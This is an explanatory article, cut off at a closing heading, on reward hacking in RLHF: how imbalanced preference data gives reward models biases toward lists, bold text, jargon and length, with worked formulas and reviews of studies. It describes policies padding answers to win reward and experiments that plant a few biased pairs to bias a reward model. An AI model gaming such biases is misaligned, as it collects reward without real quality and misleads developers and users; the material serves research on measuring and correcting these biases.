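# Reward hacking through imbalanced preference data: position, length and pattern biases in LLM reward models

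## How preference pairs train a reward model, and a reward model trains a policy

Reward hacking means gaining reward without the improvement the designers meant the reward to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. The best-known cases come from games. In 2016, an OpenAI program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop through three targets for points instead of finishing the race.

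Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an everyday question, so developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one a person, or another model, prefers. They train a reward model on many such pairs to score the quality of a response. The language model in training, called the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its weakness is that the reward model is only a substitute for people's judgement. If the preferred responses in the training pairs are more often longer, formatted as lists, or shown first, the reward model can learn to reward those traits instead of quality.

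### From a question to a preference pair

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) presents two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" side by side. The short answer is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. The long answer has a title, a numbered list of things to try tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a rule of thumb, and a closing line about seeing a clinician if the trouble persists.

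A preference pair consists of two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A labeler might reasonably choose the long answer because it adds advice on morning light and a fixed wake time. But that answer is also longer, full of lists, and chattier, and the "chosen" label doesn't separate these features from the advice.

The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers the contractors had written, and then had the contractors rank four to nine model outputs for each prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairs per ranking. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so for roughly one comparison in four, the label depended on who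 labeled it.

Human preference labeling is slow and expensive, and models now do much of it. According to Lambert, most of the popular open datasets for preference tuning now use a strong model to rate other models' outputs and pick the chosen and rejected responses. Some developers skip the rating step. For two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The larger model presumably writes the better answer most of the time, but any consistent difference in style between the two models also correlates with the label.

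This stage usually discards the strength of a preference. Even when labelers give ratings from 1 to 5, the common practice is to keep only which response was preferred, so slight and strong preferences look the same in the training data.

### Fitting scores to the choices

The standard reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Instead of predicting the next word, it reads the prompt and a response and returns one number, the score r. Training ties these scores to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B as the logistic function of the score difference:

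P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to one. The training loss for a single pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the labeler actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The last column of the table gives the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap, which equals the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer.

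| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Probability given to the labeler's choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down. The push is strong when the model scores the rejected response higher and very weak once the chosen response scores much higher.

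The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.) The loss also doesn't depend on which features of the responses produce the gap. In the sleep example, a reward model can lower its loss equally well by rewarding the advice about morning light or by rewarding bullet points. Which of the two it learns depends on the rest of the dataset, because a single pair can't settle it. An imbalance in the dataset, meaning a feature that appears more often in chosen than in rejected responses, makes the model more likely to reward that feature.

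Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate at which two labelers agreed with each other, but overall accuracy doesn't show which features of the text the models used to make these predictions.

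### Scalar reward models and generative judges

The model just described is a scalar reward model, which reads one response at a time and returns a number. The other common kind is the generative judge, a language model that reads one or more responses and writes out a verdict or scores. Names for the two kinds vary across the literature. For example, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call them discriminative and generative judges in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*.

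*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines the scalar model as a function from a query and one response to a real number, and the pairwise evaluator as a function from a query and two responses to 0 or 1. A generative judge also needs instructions. In the setup that *RRC* (2026) describes, the model receives a natural-language instruction, the prompt and two responses, and generates text that expresses a preference.

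Lambert reprints a well-known instruction of this sort from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. With the sleep question, the judge would see the short answer labeled "Assistant A" and the long one labeled "Assistant B". It would briefly compare them, then give a verdict of A, B or tie. The judge is also instructed not to let the order or length of the answers influence it, an early sign that people had noticed both problems. A developer can use an off-the-shelf model this way, or train one specially on preference pairs.

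A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect its score, but order can affect a pairwise judge, which has to read one answer first. A generative judge also writes a rationale that a person can inspect. This was part of its appeal, although *RubricBench* (2026) warns that without explicit constraints such judges often fabricate critiques to justify a biased verdict. The more recent remedy is the rubric, a list of specific checks that the judge works through for each response.

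### Training the policy, and keeping it near its starting point

The policy starts out as a language model that already follows instructions, typically the same one that supplied responses for the pairs. The obvious goal would be to maximize its average reward. In practice developers subtract a penalty. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the usual objective, averaged over prompts:

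maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the starting model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's probability for it. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference to write the long sleep answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty for that answer is about 0.23 points of reward.

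The penalty exists because a reward model has learned only from text of a certain kind, and its scores become less reliable as the policy drifts from that text. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty specifically to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model. The penalty grows with distance from the starting model in any direction, so it penalizes better advice as much as extra padding if both are equally unlike the starting model's prose. Lambert notes that many developers who train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers have removed the penalty entirely.

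There are four main ways of putting the reward to work.

Best-of-n is the simplest method and doesn't train the policy. The policy generates n answers to the sleep question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling selects answers the same way but then fine-tunes the policy on them, often choosing from 10 to 30 candidates per prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the penalized objective has a known exact solution, which lets a developer rewrite the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. The loss has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry loss above, with the score of a response replaced by β times the logarithm of policy probability over reference probability:

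loss = −log σ(β × [log(policy/reference) for chosen − log(policy/reference) for rejected])

Training on the sleep pair therefore makes the long answer more likely relative to the short one. In practice, the probabilities of both answers often fall, but the rejected answer's falls further. In its original, offline form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so any imbalance in them affects the policy directly. In online rounds, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model or a judge marks which is chosen and which rejected, and DPO trains on the new pairs. Lambert judges DPO to be slightly worse in quality than full reinforcement learning and still widely used because it is much simpler to run.

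Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. Another model, the value function, estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. A positive advantage makes the words of that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. PPO also clips the update, so once a word's probability has moved by a set fraction in the desired direction, that batch of data pushes it no further. Clipping limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point over all updates.

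Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops the value function and compares answers with each other. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers about sleep score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 would give the same advantages. When the reward model gives a group of answers nearly equal scores, GRPO magnifies the small differences between them, and if those differences reflect the number of bullet points, the update reinforces bullet points. Some researchers have proposed leaving out the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which the answers hardly vary in correctness.

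### Where the hacking comes in

All four methods favour responses with higher scores, and none of them checks whether the score is right. Zhou and colleagues explain that a judgement should ideally depend only on how well each response does the task, but in practice it also depends on attributes irrelevant to the task, such as verbosity or formatting, and on the context in which the judge sees the response. They call this bias when those extra factors systematically shift the judgement while the quality of the responses stays fixed. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't do the arithmetic has made an error, not shown a bias. A policy could exploit either, but a bias is more useful to it because the same trick works on many prompts.

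Suppose a policy has learned to answer every question in the style of the long sleep answer. When a user asks whether a shop is open on Sundays, it writes a title, two lists and some closing advice. The reward model scores this above a plain "yes", so the policy is reward hacking. Longer answers after training are not enough to show reward hacking, though, since a policy may also lengthen an answer with useful content, such as advice on morning light that helps people sleep.

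An imbalance in the preference pairs can lead to this behaviour by biasing the reward model's scores, which then change the policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the same sequence, in which skewed training pairs give the reward model an opportunity to rely on a surface feature, and the policy then optimizes for that feature. Neither step is automatic. A slight imbalance may have little effect on the reward model, and the policy can only act on traits it controls. It can pad its answers, but it can't control whether a judge reads them first or second.

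## How imbalance in the pairs becomes a bias in the reward

We can see how an imbalance becomes a bias by sorting 1,000 preference pairs by whether each response contains a list, then counting the pairs in each group. The counts here are invented for illustration.

| | Rejected response has a list | Rejected response has no list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen response has a list | 300 | 262 |
| Chosen response has no list | 138 | 300 |

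Suppose a reward model scores each response on its content and adds a fixed bonus, b, if the response contains a list. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so the bonus cancels out in the 300 pairs where both responses have lists, and it doesn't apply in the 300 pairs with no lists. Changing b therefore doesn't change the loss on those 600 pairs, so they give no gradient for b.

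That leaves the 400 discordant pairs, in which exactly one response has a list. If nothing else separates the responses, the loss on these pairs is:

loss = −262 × log σ(b) − 138 × log σ(−b)

Each of the 262 pairs pushes b up with strength 1 − σ(b), and each of the 138 pushes it down with strength σ(b). The pushes balance when σ(b) = 262/400 = 0.655, which gives:

b = ln(262/138) = ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64

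The fitted model therefore gives the response with the list a 65.5% chance of winning, exactly the rate at which such responses won in the data. A hundred times as many pairs with the same split would produce the same bonus. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the general point that more data or a larger model can reduce some of a reward model's error, but not the part that comes from spurious correlations in the data.

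In many pairs, both responses use a list or neither does, but the two responses almost never have exactly the same length. When a judge reads them together, they also always differ in position, because one comes first.

### The imbalance in a real dataset

The 65.5% comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair was structured as a list, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which gives a bonus of about 0.18 by the same formula. Bharadwaj and colleagues published the percentages but not the bonuses, which are calculated here on the assumption that the responses don't differ in any other way.

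The 54.4% figure for jargon may be due to chance. If 400 of the sampled pairs were discordant in jargon, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so the figure would be hard to distinguish from an even split. The figure for structure would still be much too far from 50% to be explained by chance.

People made only a small share of these choices, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them all as the choices of human annotators. Of the original 81,973 pairs, an existing reward model called ArmoRM labeled 59,539, GPT-4 labeled 8,504, and people labeled 13,930, or 17% (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). The sample comes from a later version of about 77,000 pairs, made after the developers removed some ArmoRM-labeled pairs whose prompts overlapped with a benchmark. In the ArmoRM portion, the chosen response is the one ArmoRM scored highest of five responses,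 and the rejected response is the one it scored lowest. So the 65.5% mostly reflects the scores of one earlier reward model.

Summaries of preference data often give only the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have a feature. This can hide how lopsided the discordant pairs are, where only one response has the feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and found exclamation marks in 18.5% of preferred responses and 15.8% of the others. With these percentages, the preferred response would be the one with exclamation marks in 54% of discordant pairs if no pair had them on both sides, but in 63% if 12% of all pairs did.

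### When an imbalance is a fault

A feature that is imbalanced in a dataset is spurious only if it predicts the label without making the response better. Labelers may prefer a response with a list because the list is useful, as it probably is when someone asks for five countries that start with S. The response may also be better for other reasons, such as coming from a stronger model that happens to use more bullet points. Or labelers may habitually pick whatever looks organized. A reward model should give credit for a list only when the list itself helps, which depends on the prompt.

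The same table can arise in any of these ways. Suppose the labelers of the 400 discordant pairs ignore formatting completely and pick the better-informed answer three times out of four. If the answer with the list is better informed in 324 pairs and the plain answer in the other 76, the list wins 243 + 19 = 262 times, as before. A reward model that could judge content would fit these labels with a bonus of ln 3, about 1.1, for being better informed and no bonus for lists. A reward model that couldn't judge content would give lists a bonus of 0.64.

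Real reward models can judge content to some extent, but bullet points are much easier to detect than accuracy, so the models probably rely on both. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis that traces reliance on spurious features to two quantities, "mean spurious bias" and "core–spurious correlation". Roughly, the first is how much the labels favour the feature on average, and the second is how much the feature tends to occur alongside real quality.

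Zhang and colleagues tested ArmoRM, the main labeler for Skywork, on pairs of responses that were identical except that one used a list. It preferred the list 50.5% of the time, which is essentially no preference. In the same test for bold text, it preferred bold 98% of the time. If ArmoRM doesn't favour lists as such, the lists in Skywork's chosen responses probably came with something else that it does favour, which would explain part of the list imbalance. This is only a hint, because the test used different prompts and ArmoRM didn't label the whole dataset.

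*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents the problem as a causal diagram that runs from the prompt and the two responses, through two quantities, to the preference label. The contextual signal, S, measures how much better one response meets the needs of this particular prompt. The artifact, A, covers differences between the responses that have nothing to do with the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase. The label depends only on S and A. A good reward model would predict the label from S alone, as if A had no effect on it.

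They prove that ordinary reward model training can't always tell whether that arrow exists. Their proof uses the extreme case in which S and A are perfectly correlated. Suppose A is always twice S in the training pairs. Then these three rules for scoring one response's advantage over the other are equivalent:

3S  or  S + A  or  −S + 2A

All three rules give the same number on every training pair, so they have the same loss. They differ on a pair that breaks the pattern. If one response has more padding but is no better (S = 0, A = 2), the rules give it an advantage of 0, 2 and 4 respectively. More training on the original pairs would not show which rule the model had learned.

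Real correlations are weaker than this, but a reward model can still score well by using a shortcut. If 80% of winning responses are longer, as Liu and colleagues point out, the model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It can also ignore the prompt, because both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic. One way to estimate the artifact is therefore to score the same two responses under an unrelated prompt. Any preference that remains can't come from how well either response answers the question. Liu and colleagues use the same idea to build extra training pairs.

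Dependence on the prompt is only a rough guide to which features the reward should count, though. Correct spelling improves almost any answer, but it would be an artifact under the diagram because it doesn't depend on the prompt. A list is an artifact by default but becomes part of the signal when the user asks for one.

Wang and colleagues instead use a definition that starts from a named feature. For example, a reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if its score for a response would have been the same had the length been different. This standard is clear, but someone has to decide beforehand that length shouldn't count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that "true" causality in their method means what the user believes to be true.

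Comparing labelers can help in some cases. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, model each labeler with a separate reward function and look for the factors they all share. They prove that these shared factors are the genuine ones if every labeler responds to every genuine quality and no spurious factor influences all of them. The proof also assumes that each labeler's reward is a linear function of the underlying factors. But if every labeler has the same habit, nothing in the labels distinguishes that habit from a real cause of quality. ArmoRM alone labeled nearly three-quarters of the original Skywork pairs, so those pairs have no second labeler for comparison.

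Settling the question requires information from outside the labels, such as the labelers' reasons or an experiment on the responses. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses written rationales to steer the reward model away from features that correlate with the label without causing it, and tests this method on robot tasks.

### Reward models and people on rewritten pairs

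Bharadwaj and colleagues ran such an experiment with counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. GPT-4o answered a query, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online participants, except for vagueness, where the queries were about language-technology research and the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

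Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured how strongly the difference in each feature between two responses correlated with which one was chosen. A positive correlation means that the response with more of the feature tended to win. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but the difference in sign seems more important than the ratio, because it means the model tended to favor features that people slightly disfavored.

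This is good evidence that reward models and people disagree about these features. Bharadwaj and colleagues also take it as a sign that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data, but the evidence for that is weaker.

All four reward models in the study were trained on Skywork. Without a similar model trained on balanced pairs, there is no way to tell how much of the bias came from that data and how much was already in the language models the developers started from.

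The −0.12 is also the wrong baseline for amplification, because it comes from people who took no part in labeling Skywork. The right baseline is the correlation for the training labels, which Bharadwaj and colleagues computed separately and found to be positive for both structure and jargon. People in the experiment liked jargon less than one would expect from the training labels, so part of the gap for jargon is a disagreement between two sets of judges.

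The way a reward model makes a choice matters too. It picks whichever response scores higher, however small the difference. Suppose a model has learned a bonus of 0.18 for jargon, exactly matching the 54.4% in its training data. If two responses are otherwise equal, the one with jargon will score higher every single time. A weak preference, copied faithfully from the data, can therefore look like a very strong one on pairs with no other differences. A high correlation on counterfactual pairs is what one would expect even without any amplification. (The bias isn't harmless on that account, since best-of-n sampling also just takes the highest score.)

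### Planting a bias in clean data

A reward model's bias does not always match the imbalance in its training data. In the training data of the reward model FsfairX, exclamation marks were slightly less common in preferred responses (15.4%) than in the others (15.9%). Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that on pairs differing only in exclamation marks, FsfairX preferred the version with them 28.5% of the time. Exclamation marks were also less common in preferred responses in the training data of another model, Zephyr (22.5% against 24.0%), yet Zephyr preferred the version with them 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call both results consistent with the training data, but the Zephyr result clearly isn't. Zephyr is a DPO model whose reward is computed from its own probabilities, so other differences could be responsible.

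They also ran a controlled experiment, which is much more informative. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several models' responses to each prompt, and took 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.0. Their base set excluded all samples containing the pattern under study, either lists or bold text.

They then planted a small number of biased pairs. To make one, they took a response that had the pattern, removed the pattern from a copy, and marked the original as chosen. For each mixture, they trained a reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for one pass over the data and tested it on 200 pairs made the same way. An unbiased model should prefer the version with the pattern about 50% of the time. The numbers of planted pairs in the table are calculated from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report.

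| Planted pairs | Share of the base set | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | 79.5% | Not reported |

With 200 test pairs, the standard error is around 3.5 points, so the jump from 51% to 71.5% for lists is far too big to be chance. The 57.5% for bold before any planting is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a bias that survived the removal of all bold text from the training data. But elsewhere in the paper, a model trained without any pairs containing bold text or lists preferred bold only 49% of the time.

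The two-by-two table explains most of how 100 pairs out of more than 70,000 could have such an effect. Removing every list from the base set also removes every pair that is discordant in lists, so the remaining data doesn't determine the bonus for a list. In all 100 planted pairs, the response with the list is preferred. The formula then gives ln(100/0), which has no finite value, so each planted pair keeps pushing the bonus higher, however large it gets. The push weakens as the score gap grows and stops when training ends. Because the two responses in a planted pair are otherwise identical, the model can't lower its loss on that pair by getting better at judging content.

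If the base set had kept 7,000 pairs in which only one response had a list, split evenly between lists preferred and lists rejected, adding the same 100 planted pairs would make the split 3,600 to 3,500. The bonus would then be about 0.03. A base set with no lists has no evidence for or against them, so it can't dilute the effect of the planted pairs as a balanced set would.

The starting model probably also made the bias easier to learn. The version of Llama 3 that Zhang and colleagues used already writes a lot of lists and bold text, so the reward model presumably only had to learn that lists go with higher scores, not what a list is. But counting alone doesn't explain why 100 pairs were enough for lists while bold text needed about 500 for a large effect.

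Wang and colleagues planted a bias that some of the pairs contradict, by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected response with 20% probability. Here the formula gives a finite bonus of ln 4, or about 1.4. They report only how often the trained policy used the phrase. This is weak evidence about the reward model, because the policy had already learned the phrase from the chosen responses before reinforcement learning began. The phrase also isn't clearly a fault in this setting, since the user suggests the correct answer in every prompt.

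The claim that less than 1% biased data is enough to bias a reward model therefore applies to data from which the pattern had first been removed. In ordinary data, the natural discordant pairs have far more influence. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the UltraFeedback pairs without removing or planting anything, it preferred lists 92.5% of the time and bold text 89% of the time, both higher than in any run with planted pairs.

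## Length bias

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to favour longer responses beyond what their content warrants. The two responses in a preference pair almost always differ in length, so nearly every pair gives the model some evidence about whether longer responses are preferred. The bias is hard to measure because a longer response often does contain more of what the user wants, and none of the usual measures completely separates extra words from extra content.

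### How researchers measure it

The simplest measure is how often the preferred response is the longer one, which can be calculated without a reward model. At 50%, length doesn't predict the label. A higher figure means that the labels favor longer responses but, as with lists, it doesn't show why. The measure also treats one extra word the same as one extra page.

Another measure is the correlation between a reward model's scores and the lengths of the responses. A correlation of 1 means that scores rise perfectly in step with length, and 0 means that there is no overall trend. The result depends heavily on which responses are included. Suppose a reward model gives every answer about shop opening hours a score of 1 and every answer about sleep a score of 3, whatever their lengths. If the sleep answers are longer, scores and lengths rise together across the whole pool, even though the model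 gives long and short answers to the same question the same score. Preference pairs and best-of-n sampling only compare answers to the same question, so this correlation would not affect them.

Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt and then averaging removes this problem but not the other one. If the longer answers to a prompt really are better, even a perfect reward model will show a positive correlation.

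Padded counterfactual pairs are the test that comes closest to the definition of length bias. The researcher lengthens a response without adding substance and checks whether the reward model's score changes. But padding usually affects quality too. It can bury the answer, and the language model that rewrites the response can introduce mistakes, so a lower score for the padded version may be justified. The score may also change with one style of padding but not with another.

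### The findings of 2023

Researchers noticed early that models wrote longer answers after RLHF, but they mostly attributed this to PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the earlier stages, the preference data and the reward models, using three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which of two answers to a technical question was preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one prompted to be better and the other worse, so nobody had to choose between them.

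| Dataset | Source of the labels | Accuracy of always picking the longer response | Accuracy of the reward model | Reward–length correlation within prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | Human labelers | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Prompts to the writing model | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

In all three datasets, the preferred response tends to be the longer one. The tendency is strongest in RLCD, presumably because the model wrote less when asked to be unhelpful. RLCD had no labelers, so a labeler preference for long answers can't explain it.

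The size of the tilt doesn't predict the size of the correlation, since WebGPT has the weakest tilt and the strongest correlation. Its 55.7% win rate for longer responses corresponds to a length bonus of only about 0.23 under the formula from the previous section. As with jargon, even a small bonus can produce a high correlation if little else affects the scores. That seems to be what happened on WebGPT, where the trained reward model was less than six points more accurate than always picking the longer response.

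To find out where the correlation came from, Singhal and colleagues tracked the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the average gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, whether or not that matched the label. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which length gives the right answer, has a disproportionate effect on training.

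Their follow-up only partly supports this explanation. They retrained the reward models on roughly the half of the data where confidence had been low. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, and accuracy dropped on all three datasets.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset and used it to score 4,000 responses from a fine-tuned language model. The scores rose with length. The researchers rightly object that length alone shouldn't decide how helpful or harmless a response is, but the trend doesn't show that length alone decided the scores. They plot all 4,000 responses together, so differences between prompts may explain part of the trend, and the longer responses may also have been better.

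### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to train length bias out of their reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this worked on five scalar reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model. The Llama-based Skywork model led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, when the paper was written.

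The main test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. Llama then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose while keeping the answer, which raised its average length to 477 words. Each reward model had to choose between the incorrect solution and one of the two correct versions. A reward model unaffected by padding should pick the correct solution equally often in both cases.

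The table shows these results alongside two correlations from the same paper. The pooled figures are rank correlations across all responses in RewardBench 2. The within-prompt figures come from 64 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions.

| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution | Picks the padded correct solution | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation |
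| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

DeBERTa shows classic length bias. It doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but when padding makes the correct solution longer, it scores that solution higher 84% of the time. Its pooled correlation is also unlikely to reflect quality, because the model gave RewardBench 2's chosen and rejected responses almost the same average score.

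The four newer models instead lose 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution is padded. The AllenAI model prefers the wrong solution 19% of the time when the right one is concise and 44% when it is verbose. Penalizing padding would be reasonable if both solutions were correct, but here it often makes the model prefer the wrong one. Fein and colleagues hold that verbosity alone shouldn't make a model prefer an incorrect answer, but they don't ask reward models to ignore length altogether.

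They think the developers' efforts to remove the preference for long responses went too far. This is plausible but untested, since the study did not include versions of the newer models trained without those efforts. The evidence for the older pattern also comes from DeBERTa alone, which differs from the other models in age, size and design and does no better than chance on the maths.

How much length bias remains therefore depends on the measure. For the AllenAI model, the pooled correlation suggests a preference for longer responses, the padding test suggests a strong preference against them, and the within-prompt correlation is close to zero. On 64 natural solutions to each GSM8K problem, the within-prompt correlations of the four newer models all lie between −0.03 and 0.03. The padded solutions were much longer than the originals and written to be wordy, so a model can give them lower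 scores even if ordinary differences in length have almost no effect on its scores.

These within-prompt figures are all far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. Part of the drop probably reflects weaker length bias. But DeBERTa, which is clearly biased, also reaches only 0.17 on AlpacaEval and 0.30 on GSM8K, so differences in the prompts and responses used must explain some of it.

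Fein and colleagues also looked for the bias inside the models. They averaged each reward model's internal activations over verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and treated the difference as a "length direction". Then they removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is close to its accuracy on concise solutions. The Skywork model built on Llama barely changed. In most of these models, a single direction accounts for much of padding's effect on the scores.

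The choice of measure also matters when judging corrections. Removing the length direction from the AllenAI model raised its pooled correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, which would look like a failure by that measure alone. An earlier method, which calibrates scores after training, cut the average pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 but slightly increased the average size of the within-prompt correlation. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant measure for best-of-n.

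### The shape of the relation

A correlation summarises the relation between length and reward as a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) checked whether the relation is straight in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, here on a version of the HH data. A second, small network, which can learn a curved relation, then receives only the length of each response and learns to produce a number that tracks the reward model's score as closely as possible.

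The fitted score rises almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), then flattens and in some cases falls slightly.

A simple correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token, but this can't match a length bias that levels off. Suppose, for illustration, that the bias adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 per token removes the bias up to 100 tokens, but then lowers the reward by 0.01 for each further token. A penalty of 0.005 leaves half the bias up to 100 tokens and still lowers the reward by 0.005 for each token after that.

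| Response length in tokens | Bias before correction | After subtracting 0.01 per token | After subtracting 0.0025 per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

The steep penalty corrects the bias for short responses but lowers the scores of long ones far too much. The gentle penalty is correct at 400 tokens but still scores responses of around 100 tokens too high relative to shorter and longer ones. Reducing the correlation between score and length to zero doesn't guarantee a better result, because a score that rises and then falls as length increases can also have zero correlation.

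Zhao and colleagues saw something like the gentle case in ODIN, a reward model that has separate outputs for quality and length and uses a linear measure to keep them apart. In best-of-8 sampling, ODIN picked fewer very long responses, but mainly shifted to medium-length ones. FiMi-RM instead trains the reward model until its scores no longer correlate with the fitted curve.

The curve shows the average score at each length, so it reflects differences in quality as well as bias. Very short responses may score low because they leave out something the user needed, and the curve may flatten because most questions in the data need no more than 100 tokens to answer. A correction that removes the whole curve also removes any score differences that quality justified. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may partly depend on length, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for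 a longer answer.

### When a longer answer is the better one

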